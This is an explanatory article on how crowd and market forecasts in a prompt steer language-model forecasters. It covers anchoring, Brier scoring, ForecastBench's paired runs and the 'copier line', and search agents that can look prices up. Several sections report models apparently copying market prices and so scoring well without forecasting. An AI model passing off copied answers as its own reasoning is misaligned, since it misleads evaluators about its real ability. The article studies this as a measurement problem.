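# How crowd and market forecasts visible in context steer language-model forecasters

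## What does it mean for a language model to anchor on a crowd forecast?

Language-model forecasting means using large language models to estimate the probability of future events, such as an election result or a central bank's next decision. Researchers take many of their test questions from prediction markets, such as Polymarket and Kalshi, and from forecasting sites, such as Metaculus. These platforms publish a probability for each question, based on the judgments of many people. This probability is a crowd forecast, and it is often in the model's context when the model answers.

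Suppose a user asks a model whether a government will call an early election before June, and the prompt includes the current market price, 60%. The model writes a few paragraphs about polls and coalition partners and answers 61%. The polls may really point to about 61%, or the model may have added a point to the market price without doing any forecasting of its own. The written reasoning doesn't settle which happened, because a model can produce plausible paragraphs about polls in either case.

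When models anchor on a crowd forecast, comparing their answers may measure the crowd's forecast instead of the models' own ability. *JockeyBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed pre-race odds to models that were forecasting horse races. Every model tested converged on the market price, and the benchmark could no longer distinguish between them. Training a model on such answers may reward it for repeating the crowd, which doesn't help on questions that no crowd has forecast.

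### Where the 60% comes from

A prediction market trades contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents, before fees, by buying at 60 cents, and buying pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the chance is 50% sells, which pushes the price down. So traders read a price of 60 cents as a probability of 60%. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) treats market prices as the best available stand-in for an event's true probability.

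The other kind of crowd forecast is a community prediction. Forecasters on a site such as Metaculus state their probabilities without trading contracts, and the site publishes an aggregate in which errors in opposite directions partly cancel. A market price isn't an average in this sense, since people who trade more have more influence on it.

That difference seems to matter for accuracy. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, studied trading records that Kalshi supplied from the 2024 US election. The traders did not resemble the electorate (86% were men and half were under 30), yet in the national race the four markets without a low cap on stakes had Brier scores (explained below; lower is better) of 0.166 to 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for three poll-based models. Crane and Strumpf credit the profit motive, noting that traders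 with more than 100 trades made up 93% of the volume and that the politics of their home areas did not predict which way they bet. The national scores are weak evidence alone because they rest on a single outcome, to which the markets had given a higher probability than the models had. But Kalshi's prices were also more accurate than the poll-based models in all seven battleground states and across nineteen Senate races.

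Betting crowds are also hard for language models to beat. Xie and colleagues had 29 models forecast 324 Japanese horse races without seeing the odds. The closing odds gave the winner about 2.1 times the probability it would have had if every runner were equally likely to win, while the best model gave it about 1.7 times that probability (geometric means, calculated from their log scores).

Crowd forecasts fail under some fairly predictable conditions, including thin trading. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (2026) describes a thin order book as one with so few orders that a handful of trades can move the price a long way. Crane and Strumpf's one clear exception was a group of 24 thinly traded House district contracts, which attracted under $250,000 in total and scored 0.241, worse than a poll-based model's 0.192.

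Another is staleness, where the price has not caught up with the news. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) compared Kalshi's prices during basketball games with win probabilities calculated from the state of play. When the calculated probability moved by ten points within a minute, the price moved by only about 6.4 points and took several more minutes to make up the rest. The lag after eye-catching plays was larger in markets with little trading. Closing prices before the games, however, closely matched how often teams won.

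A few minutes' lag is harmless for most forecasting questions, but the delay can be much longer when someone copies a price into a data set and a model reads it later. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, records crowd forecasts when it builds a question set, typically ten days before forecasts are due. The recorded number, called a freeze value, may be out of date by then.

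Even busy, current markets can be systematically biased. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) reports that political prices on Kalshi and Polymarket are often too close to 50%, so events priced at 70% happen more than 70% of the time. Heavy trading doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) cites Clinton and Huang's finding that 2024 markets predicted the outcome better than chance 93% of the time on PredictIt, which had the least money at stake, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But that count doesn't measure how accurate the probabilities were, and Crane and Strumpf found that PredictIt had worse Brier scores than the larger markets for the national race.

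### Scoring a forecast against the outcome and against the crowd

Take a price of 0.60, a model that answers 0.70, and an event that then happens.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The crowd scores (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16 and the model scores (0.70 − 1)² = 0.09.

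Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds proposed the Brier Index in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score). Higher is better, and always answering 50% gives 50. Here the model gets 100 × (1 − 0.3) = 70 and the crowd gets 60. An index of 70 does not mean that the forecaster got 70% of questions right. Superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments) scored 70.6 on ForecastBench when the index was introduced.

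The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. If an event has probability q and the forecaster reports r, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it vanishes when r = q. A forecaster who believes 0.70 therefore expects a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.21 from reporting 0.70, 0.22 from moving to the market's 0.60, and 0.30 from claiming certainty. If forecasts were instead scored by the probability they placed on what happened, with higher scores better, the same forecaster would expect 0.58 from reporting 0.70 and 0.70 from claiming certainty, so the rule would reward exaggeration. The Brier Index has this flaw when applied to one question at a time, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction of March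 2026. ForecastBench averages the Brier scores before converting the result to the index, which leaves the ranking of forecasters unchanged.

The Brier score is attractive as a training signal because it is proper. *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), for instance, rewards a model with one minus its Brier score, which is 0.91 in the example. But a proper score only encourages the model to report its final probability honestly. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) spells out that the best report is the probability that follows from whatever evidence the model has gathered. If that evidence includes a market price, the best report uses the price, and a given probability earns the same score whether it came from research or from the crowd.

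A crowd-relative reward is the crowd's Brier score minus the model's. Here it is 0.16 − 0.09 = 0.07, which is positive because the model did better. If the event had not happened, the reward would have been 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. A model that submits the crowd's forecast of 0.60 gets zero either way. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for benchmarks that measure this kind of improvement over the crowd, because human forecasters can also see the crowd's number and have a reason to improve on it.

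Such a reward should measure deviation skill, the ability to depart from the crowd forecast in ways that bring the forecast closer to the truth on average. Moving from 0.60 to 0.70 improves the expected score only if the event's probability is above the midpoint, 0.65. At a true probability of 0.70, the expected gain is just 0.01, while the gain on any single question is either +0.07 or −0.13. The average gain would reach two standard errors above zero only after around 340 independent questions like this one, so one good call against the market is almost no evidence of skill.

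### Anchoring, deference and agreement

Anchoring means being pulled toward a number one has been shown, whether or not the number carries information. In the classic demonstration, from *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune and asked subjects whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on. Subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65. A 55-point gap between two meaningless numbers moved the median by 20 points, and paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

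The wheel makes this a clean experiment because its number carries no information about the United Nations, so any pull toward it is a mistake. A market price carries information about the event. A model that moves from 75% to 61% on seeing a price of 60% may therefore be making the same mistake, or it may be sensibly deferring to the combined judgment of better-informed people. Deference is justified when the crowd forecast is the better guide, and the fact that a model moved doesn't show whether it was.

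A model's forecast can also match the market price independently. A model that reached 61% from the polls alone would have given the same answer without the price in its prompt, as would a model that had the price in its prompt but did not use it.

We can't distinguish these cases from the answer alone, because we don't know what the model would have forecast without seeing the price. Suppose the final forecast is a weighted average of the model's own estimate and a price of 60%. If the final forecast is 61% and the model's own estimate was 90%, the weight on the price is about 97%. That weight falls to one half if the model's own estimate was 62%, and to zero if it was 61%.

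Changing the number in the prompt would help. Put 30% there instead, with everything else the same, and independent agreement predicts another 61%, while anchoring and deference both predict something lower. Then say that the 30% came from a random-number generator. A model that was deferring to the crowd should now disregard it, and a model that still drifts toward 30% is anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense. (A real model could easily do some of each.)

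The forecasting literature mostly uses "anchor" more loosely. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, puts the market price into the prompt "as an anchor" to help the forecaster, without implying bias. Afifi and colleagues also treat the anchor as useful information, and use "anchor-worth" for the accuracy that a model loses when it can't see the price.

Copying is a narrower term that means submitting the crowd forecast unchanged or nearly so, whatever the cause. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 returned the exact market value on 26 of 122 ForecastBench questions. An answer of 61% when the market price is 60% would look like copying under any reasonable tolerance, but two competent forecasters working separately would sometimes come that close too.

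### How the number reaches the model

A crowd forecast can get to a model by four routes, and closing one leaves the others open.

- The experimenter supplies it in the prompt. Murphy notes that the three leading ForecastBench systems he compared against, as of April 2026, all used the crowd estimate in this way on market questions.
- The model fetches it, through a web search or a tool that returns market prices. Afifi and colleagues withhold their price tools when they want forecasts based on evidence alone, and they also block prediction-market sites and known mirrors of them.
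- A news article quotes it. Campaign coverage routinely reports betting odds, and a block on market sites does nothing about a newspaper. The other filters that Afifi and colleagues describe look for information from after the forecast date, so an earlier article that gives the odds could pass.
- The model remembers it from training. Paleka and colleagues point to a question on the site Manifold about whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it, and explaining their bets, since May 2023, so a model trained on later web pages may have absorbed both the odds and the arguments.

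Experimenters have the most control over the first route. They can run a price-visible condition, with the crowd forecast in the prompt, and a price-hidden one, without it. If the model can search, the price stays hidden only if filters keep the forecast out of the search results. Memory is harder to control, because filtering the prompt or the search results doesn't remove what the model learned in training. The surest protection is to ask about events on which nobody had published a forecast when the model's training data ended. A remembered forecast may still be detectable, because it is as old as the training data. If the crowd forecast has moved since then, the model's answer should be pulled toward the out-of-date price.

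## How closely do models follow a market price placed in the prompt?

Most of the public evidence comes from ForecastBench, because its organizers run some models both with and without the price. They release 500 questions every two weeks. Half are market questions taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One from September 2025 was whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 uniformed casualties by the end of that month. The other half are dataset questions, which software generates from public time series, such as whether the Philippines will see more riots than its recent average. Dataset questions have no crowd forecast for a model to copy, because nobody trades on them.

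*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) supplies each market question with a freeze value, the crowd forecast from ten days before forecasts are due. The organizers need those ten days to survey human forecasters. Teams entering language models receive the questions only 24 hours before the deadline, when a system with a search tool could find a newer price.

Since October 2025 there have been two main leaderboards. The Baseline board ranks models that run without tools, extra training or the crowd forecast. The Tournament board allows any enhancement, and the organizers put the freeze value in the prompts of the models they run for it. Outside teams can also enter their own systems, and they usually don't publish their prompts. Claims that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters are based on the Tournament board.

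### The first comparisons

In the preprint of *ForecastBench*, Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo the same step-by-step prompt with and without the market price (the "freeze value"). On 912 market forecasts, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.083 without the price and 0.051 with it. On dataset questions, it scored 0.175 both times. The published paper reports the same pattern for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the smaller set of questions that humans also answered. The price improved its market score from 0.133 to 0.107 and left its dataset score at 0.138, so its overall score improved from 0.136 to 0.122.

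These figures probably overstate how much the price helped. While a market question was still open, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts against the previous day's crowd forecast, so a model that copied the price would get a nearly perfect score as long as the price didn't move, whether or not the crowd was right. Many of the questions must have been open, because always answering 50% scored 0.16 on the preprint's market questions, and it would have scored exactly 0.25 if they had all resolved.

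On the full question set in the published paper, adding news articles to a prompt that already contained the price worsened Claude 3.5 Sonnet's market score from 0.078 to 0.101 and GPT-4o's from 0.069 to 0.084. On the smaller human question set, GPT-4o did slightly better with the news. Where scores worsened, the articles may have given the models reasons to move away from a price that was better than their own judgment. But scoring against the crowd penalizes most moves away from the price, including good ones.

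### GPT-4.5 and the shortcut

In October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions, even though several newer models had entered. Bastani and colleagues compared its forecasts with the market prices in its prompts and found a correlation of 0.994, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. The median gap between forecast and price was half a percentage point, and 26 of 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. They concluded that GPT-4.5 and several other models were simply copying the prices.

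The correlation is the weakest part of this evidence, because a model that halved every price would correlate perfectly with the market but almost never match it. High correlations are also easy to get on this benchmark, since about half the market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%, and any two competent forecasters will mostly agree about which outcomes are nearly certain. The tiny median gap and the exact matches are stronger evidence, although some of the matches could be questions where both the forecast and the price were 1%. The organizers wrote the prompt, so we know GPT-4.5 saw the price.

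Bastani and colleagues found that copying also affected the measured rate of progress. The best models' market scores improved by 0.015 Brier points a year with the price in the prompt, and by 0.036 without it, on the Baseline board. Copying would produce roughly this pattern, because the score of a model that copies the price depends on the market's accuracy, which doesn't improve when a company releases a better model. However, models without the price also started with worse scores and had more room to improve, so copying may not explain the whole difference between the two rates.

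### What copying the price would score

A high score on market questions is hard to interpret without knowing what score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. Dominus (2026) calculated that score in *The Copier Line*, using ForecastBench's public code and data. The analysis is a pseudonymous forum post, so it hasn't had the review that a published paper gets.

On each market question, ForecastBench takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the Brier score of the market price. The average of these differences is the adjusted score. (It is the crowd-relative reward from the previous section with the sign reversed, so a negative number means that the forecaster beat the market.) To put it on the Brier Index, where higher is better, ForecastBench adds back C, the market's average Brier score over the whole question pool:

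index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

In August 2026, C was 0.0769. A forecaster who exactly matched the market would have an adjusted score of zero and an index of 72.26.

ForecastBench uses the market price on the day forecasts are due, while the price in the prompt, called the freeze value, is ten days older. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus found both prices, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the freeze value had 0.0843. A model that copies the freeze value should therefore score about 0.0076 worse than the market, which gives an index of 70.93. Dominus calls this the copier line.

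| Forecaster | Brier score, adjusted for difficulty | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 0.250 | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own runs, price hidden (median) | 0.235 | 51.5 |
| ForecastBench's own runs, price visible (median) | 0.102 | 68.1 |
| Copies the freeze value | 0.085 | 70.93 |
| Copies the due-date price | 0.077 | 72.26 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.060 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, entry of May 10, 2026 | 0.055 | 76.6 |

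*Market questions, August 2026. The index values are from Dominus; the Brier scores follow from the formula.*

The second and third rows come from a paired comparison in ForecastBench. The organizers run their baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the market price (the "freeze value") in the prompt and once without. Over 2,916 matched pairs in 30 runs, adding the price improved scores by a median of 15.66 index points, and 29 of the 30 runs improved. Since only the price differs within a pair, this is good evidence that the models use it.

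The median run with the price scored 68.1, while copying the price would have scored 70.93, which suggests that the models don't just copy it. They were given a good forecast and, on average, made it worse by about 0.017 Brier points, so their deviation skill, in the previous section's terms, was negative. This comparison assumes, as the copier line does, that the runs faced a typical mix of market questions. A median over many baseline runs could also hide a few strong models that improved on the price.

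The index of 51.5 for models without the price is surprisingly low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 in the published ForecastBench paper, which would be an index of about 63.5. Some of the difference is probably due to scoring, since that paper counted open questions and Dominus used only resolved ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also the best entry without the price in that comparison, while 51.5 describes a typical run and doesn't show the limit of what a language model can do on its own.

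These figures come from a pseudonymous forum post, but some are easy to check. The index levels follow from the formula, which also gives the superforecasters' published 75.6. The counts of pairs and entries depend on how Dominus processed the data files, although the post links its code. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from the same public data with a likelihood-based measure (covered in a later section). Its authors develop forecasting systems, and because it uses the same data, it isn't a fully independent check.

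### 527 entries against a newer price

Dominus then tested the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, resampling each entry's questions 2,000 times to see how much its average adjusted score could vary by chance. With so many tests, some entries will look better or worse than the market through luck, so Dominus applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none significantly better.

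The adjusted score compares forecasts with the due-date price, but the prompts contained the older freeze value, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as worse than the price they were given. A model that copied the freeze value exactly would be about 0.0076 worse than the market on average, and over enough questions the test would count it among the 442. A fairer figure is the 204 of 273 entries on the published leaderboard (75%) that scored at or below the copier line of 70.93. That count uses the price in the prompts, but it has no significance test.

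The same mismatch affects the finding that no entry was significantly better, because each entry had to beat a price ten days newer than the one in its prompt. That is a harsh standard for a model without tools. It seems reasonable for a system that can search, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave Dominus this justification for using the due-date price on the Tournament board. The post's claim that nobody could reach the due-date line by copying would be true only if no entrant could look up a current price.

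Two forecasters came close to passing. An entry from Cassi AI, which builds forecasting systems, had an adjusted score of −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055), and the median superforecaster forecast scored −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Both would have counted as significantly better than the market if they had been the only forecasters tested. But about 90 entries had scores compatible with no difference from the market, and chance alone would make around two of those appear significantly better.

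Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are fair for these two because other people had singled them out weeks earlier. This seems right for the superforecasters, since they have been the benchmark's human comparison since 2024. The argument is less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute singled out Cassi's system because it had come out ahead on market questions, presumably on many of the same forecasts that Dominus later tested. Testing a system on the data that led to its selection favors a positive result, even if someone else selected it.

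### Why a close match doesn't prove copying

Some of the strongest outside entries stay very close to the market. Dominus found that red-lizard, an anonymous entry in the top 30, was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of its forecasts. Another top-30 entry was that close on 58% of its forecasts, and several more were on 41% to 47%.

These entries may have copied the freeze value, looked up a live price on the day, or reached the same answer independently, which is easy on the half of the questions that are nearly settled. The match rate would be more informative if it covered only questions priced between, say, 20% and 80%.

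Questions on which the market moved sharply during the ten days would be even more useful. A model that relies on its prompt should forecast close to the old price, and one that looks up prices should forecast close to the new one. Independent research could also happen to produce a forecast near either price, but forecasts consistently closer to the old price would be hard to explain without copying.

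Human forecasters used the market price too. The superforecasters' question set included the freeze value for all 90 of its market questions, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Even with the price in view, the superforecasters seem to have improved on it. On the 57 of those questions that have resolved, their median forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830, against 0.1003 for the due-date price.

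### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

By late 2025, developers were claiming that their systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports this result for a system that combines news search with several forecasts of the same event. The system did worse than the market consensus on a harder set of questions from heavily traded prediction markets, so matching superforecasters on ForecastBench doesn't imply that a system can beat a good market price.

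The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 16, 2026) put Cassi's system at the top of the Tournament board and described it, along with entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system was also the first model to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions. The institute thought this was significant because market questions often concern novel, one-off events, while dataset questions suit a machine that can look up a lot of data.

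Cassi and the superforecasters were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.41), which means the data don't reveal a difference but can't rule one out, particularly when the human side of the market comparison rests on 57 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute also cautioned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the statistical method used to bridge the gap becomes less reliable with time, and that the overlapping intervals fit parity better than they fit AI outperformance.

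The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in an earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, that the superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. Subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's is meant to make the results comparable. This could fail if the market is easier to beat on some kinds of question than others, and Dominus found that forecasters do best relative to the market when the price is near 50%. But correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions changed their adjusted score by only 0.0006.

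Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* appeared about a week after the institute's announcement. Good Judgment sells forecasts made by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. It objected that the institute was comparing a single set of human forecasts from July 2024 with AI systems that keep improving. It also objected that the superforecasters had worked largely alone, when research shows that teams do better. The second objection is a bit overstated, because Karger and colleagues describe a nine-day exercise in which, from about the halfway point, the superforecasters could see and discuss each other's forecasts.

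Good Judgment also objected that the question of whether the top systems forecast independently or repackage market prices "remains entirely unexplored." The July announcement didn't mention GPT-4.5's 0.994 correlation with the prices in its prompts.

That is a fair description of the announcement, which contains no figures on how close Cassi's forecasts are to the market. The institute itself had published the GPT-4.5 finding, though, and it maintains the Baseline board, which excludes the price (it told Dominus that it plans to retire that board). There is also reason to suspect that the leading systems use the crowd forecast. Murphy found that the three leaders he compared against used it as of April 2026. Kučinskas and colleagues list one of Cassi's earlier entries as "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which looks like an abbreviation for a crowd adjustment, although a file name is weak evidence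 about a method.

Comparing Cassi with the copier line answers part of the objection. Cassi scored 76.6, well above what copying either price would score, so its system doesn't appear to be merely submitting the market's forecast. Even so, copying the freeze value would achieve about 85% of Cassi's improvement over always answering 50% (0.165 of 0.195 Brier points). Cassi and the superforecasters are competing over the remaining 15% or so, where the evidence is weakest because neither passed the corrected test against the market.

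The published indexes make the contest look more dramatic than it was. In April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI entry on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, and by August they trailed by 75.6 to 76.6, though their forecasts hadn't changed. Newer questions were harder for the market, which raised C by 37% and lowered the index of anyone whose adjusted score stayed the same. C is the same for everyone on a given day, so its rise can't explain why the lead changed. The lead changed on June 29, 50 days after the date of Cassi's entry, which is how long ForecastBench waits before ranking a new entry.

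The Forecasting Research Institute plans to collect new superforecaster predictions in the fall of 2026, which should address the complaint that the human forecasts are old. But it won't be able to measure how much the humans or the models depend on the market price unless some of each forecast without seeing it.

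## What happens when a model can look the price up for itself?

In ForecastBench's paired runs, the organizers chose whether each model saw the price. A model with search tools partly makes that choice itself. It might check the market, come across the odds in a news story, or never look, so "price-visible" means only that such a model could have found the price.

Afifi and colleagues ran the most direct test of what changes when a model can look up the price itself. They built a forecasting agent, a language model that works in a loop, choosing a tool, reading the result and choosing again. They ran several models in this loop with and without tools that return market prices, and trained one of them to do better research.

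### Research without the price

Afifi and colleagues took their questions from Polymarket, using 2,113 for training and 265 for testing. Every test question resolved after all the training questions. Each question has a cutoff date between 7 and 90 days before it resolved, and the agent has to forecast as if it were that day. They kept only questions with at least $5,000 of trading and a price between 10% and 90% at the cutoff, which removes most of the nearly settled questions.

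The agent gets up to ten turns per question. It can run three web searches, open pages (which another language model summarizes), read old versions of Wikipedia articles, pull financial and economic data that stop at the cutoff, and extrapolate trends. It is instructed to write down its current probability and evidence with each tool call, so a reader can see how the forecast changed. It finishes by submitting a probability.

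Since the events have already happened, an ordinary web search could return the answer. Afifi and colleagues therefore put three filters between the agent and the web:

- A blocklist stops the agent from opening prediction-market sites and known copies of them.
- A date filter drops pages published after the cutoff and deletes lines that contain later facts.
- Claude Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, reads each remaining result and decides whether to keep it, mainly to catch undated pages and indirect giveaways.

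Haiku made no mistakes on a set of labeled test cases. The four other models tested in this role tended to throw out usable evidence.

The filters can leave the agent with little to read. One test question, with a cutoff of June 11, was whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by June 30, 2026. Two of Claude Opus 4.5's three searches returned nothing. Opus also tried to open a Wikipedia page, but the filter rejected it because it mentioned June 18. Opus submitted 35% based on its one successful search. The crowd forecast was 11%, and the meeting didn't happen.

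Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters that uses about 3 billion at a time. It made eight attempts at each training question, and each attempt earned a reward of one minus its Brier score. The training method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each attempt with the average of its group and makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. An attempt that ended without a forecast earned 0.55, so the model could always do better by answering 50%, which earned 0.75. The price tools stayed hidden throughout training, so the model couldn't raise its reward by learning to call them.

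On the test questions, again with the price hidden, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254 (lower is better) and Opus 4.5 had 0.256. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored between 0.273 and 0.286. Afifi and colleagues present this as a small open model outperforming frontier models at about 5% of the cost per question.

But always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, and all five models did slightly worse than that. The crowd scored 0.189, so it was possible to do better. The models were probably too confident. If a forecaster is well calibrated, so that events it gives probability p happen a fraction p of the time, its expected Brier score is the average of p(1 − p). That average can't exceed 0.25, so a higher score comes from miscalibration or bad luck.

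The lead over Opus is also far too small to mean much. With 265 questions, a difference of 0.002 would reach two standard errors only if the two models' Brier scores on the same question typically differed by about 0.016 or less. For forecasts near 50%, the models would have to be within two percentage points of each other on most questions, and agents that run their own searches almost certainly disagree by more.

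Afifi and colleagues put more weight on a preselected subset, the 104 questions priced between 30% and 70%. On these, the trained model scored 0.274, Opus scored 0.281, and the other three scored between 0.295 and 0.319. They argue that training helps most when the crowd is undecided. That may be true, but a 0.007 lead on 104 questions is weak evidence for it, and every model trailed the blank 50% forecast by more than it had on the full set. The crowd scored 0.232, which was still better than the 50% forecast.

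### What the price tools were worth

With the price tools available, every model had a Brier score between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the crowd's 0.189, and none reliably beat the crowd. Hiding the tools worsened the four commercial models' scores by 0.055 to 0.075 each, and the Qwen model's score by about 0.04, with or without training. Afifi and colleagues note that these differences are several times larger than any effect of training they measured.

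The costs are also large enough to change who wins. Subtracting them from the price-hidden scores puts the trained Qwen model at about 0.214 with the price tools and Opus somewhere between 0.181 and 0.201. So Opus would lead by at least 0.013 when both models can look up the price, after trailing by 0.002 when neither can. (This is rough, since it combines rounded averages.)

Afifi and colleagues conclude that comparing models with the price available measures price-copying instead of forecasting, which seems a bit too strong. If every model had copied the price, every model would have scored 0.189. A score of 0.215 is clearly worse, so at least one model either didn't look up the price or moved away from it in the wrong direction. The comparison partly measures whether a model looks up the price and whether it sticks to that price when it is accurate.

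In one published run, the trained model had the price tools when it answered the Iran question but never called them. It spent most of its searches on Trump's first term and the 2024 campaign, and its forecast drifted from 15% to 8%. Its last search found an Al Jazeera article from April 2026 about ongoing nuclear talks, and it raised its forecast to 75%. It then read that the talks were going through intermediaries. The question required Trump to attend in person, and the model submitted 20%. That forecast scored 0.04, while the crowd's 11% would have scored 0.012.

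This is only one example, but it suggests that the Qwen model may have lost less when the tools were removed because it rarely used them to check the price. It could also have checked as often as the other models but made less use of what it found. Afifi and colleagues released records of every run, so anyone could separate the runs that fetched a price from those that didn't.

The price also improved calibration. Afifi and colleagues measured this by sorting the forecasts into ten equal groups and comparing each group's average forecast with how often the events happened. The average gap is the calibration error.

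| Condition | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Search, price hidden | 0.185 | 0.128 |
| Search, price available | 0.099 | 0.065 |
| No search, price hidden | 0.170 | 0.103 |

*Calibration error of the Qwen model, from Afifi and colleagues.*

Training reduced the error by 30% to 40% in all three conditions, but the untrained model with access to the price was still better calibrated than the trained model without it. Searching without the price didn't improve calibration and may have worsened it, possibly because a few articles made the model more confident without making it much better informed.

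The improvement in calibration with the price visible, from 0.099 to 0.065, is the hardest to interpret. The main model trained with the price tools hidden, but the paper describes the other conditions as "train/eval" pairs, which suggests that this result comes from a separate model that could also see the price during training. If so, its calibration could have improved simply because it learned to look up the price more often and submit it. The improvement would be better evidence of a general skill if the model had trained without the price.

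These errors are also noisy. With 265 questions, each group has about 27 forecasts, and even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of 0.06 or 0.07 by chance, so the trained model's 0.065 is about as low as a test of this size could measure. When the price was hidden, the untrained model forecast only 79% of the questions and the trained model nearly all of them, so the two figures also cover different sets of questions.

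### An agent that starts from the price

*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026), the first version of the paper cited earlier, tests whether an agent given the price at the start can improve on it through research. The agent uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, takes up to ten steps per question, and keeps a running summary of its probability and evidence. Murphy runs it five times on each question and averages the answers. On market questions, the prompt includes the ForecastBench freeze value, which is about ten days old.

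The first version of the paper scored forecasts by their average miss, the distance in percentage points between the forecast and the outcome (0 or 100). On 200 market questions, the freeze value missed by 9.4 points. The agent missed by 13.0 points without the price in its prompt and by 8.1 points with it. A final calibration step, which adjusts forecasts to match how often events happened, reduced the miss to 5.2 points. Murphy reported that the agent was the only system tested that significantly beat the crowd on market questions.

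In the revised paper, Murphy squares the misses before averaging them, and the agent's lead over the price is no longer statistically significant. Squaring gives a better score because the plain average miss rewards exaggeration, for the same reason that the Brier Index does when applied to one question at a time. Only 25 of the 200 events happened, so a forecaster who always answered 0% would have missed by 12.5 points on average, less than the agent did without the price in its prompt. That forecaster's Brier score would be 0.125, worse than the freeze value's 0.034.

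| Forecaster | Market questions | Brier score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy's agent | 200 | 0.026 | 0.010 to 0.044 |
| Cassi | 200 | 0.032 | 0.020 to 0.048 |
| Freeze value, no language model | 200 | 0.034 | 0.020 to 0.053 |
| Foresight-32B | 100 | 0.036 | 0.020 to 0.062 |
| Grok 4.20 | 100 | 0.042 | 0.020 to 0.068 |

*Approximate Brier scores from the revised version of Murphy's paper. Lower is better.*

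The other three systems are ForecastBench entries that search for information and use the crowd forecast. Cassi's entry predates the one that later overtook the superforecasters. Foresight-32B, from Lightning Rod Labs, and Grok 4.20, from xAI, each cover only half of the questions, so their raw scores aren't directly comparable with the rest. After an adjustment for difficulty, Foresight's Brier Index (higher is better) was 82.3 and Grok's was 77.6, compared with 81.5 for the freeze value. None of these systems significantly beat a program that only submits the price.

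Murphy's agent had the best score, and its lead of 0.008 could be real, but it could also come from very few questions. When an event priced at 20% happens, the crowd's Brier score on that question is 0.64. Three such questions on which the agent was nearly certain of the right answer would produce the whole lead. Leaked outcomes could also explain it. Murphy had a second model audit the search results for half of the data, and the model flagged information from after the forecast date on 14 of the 76 questions where the agent had searched the web. Some of those flags were false alarms, and Murphy didn't measure how much the leaks changed the forecasts.

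The agent's lead could also come from ten days of news. Dominus found that the market price on the day forecasts are due beats the freeze value by about 0.0076 on average, nearly the same as the agent's lead. An agent that found the current price and submitted it could therefore appear to have beaten the market. The comparison is rough because Murphy's questions were easier than the ones Dominus used, so a fresher price probably helped less on them.

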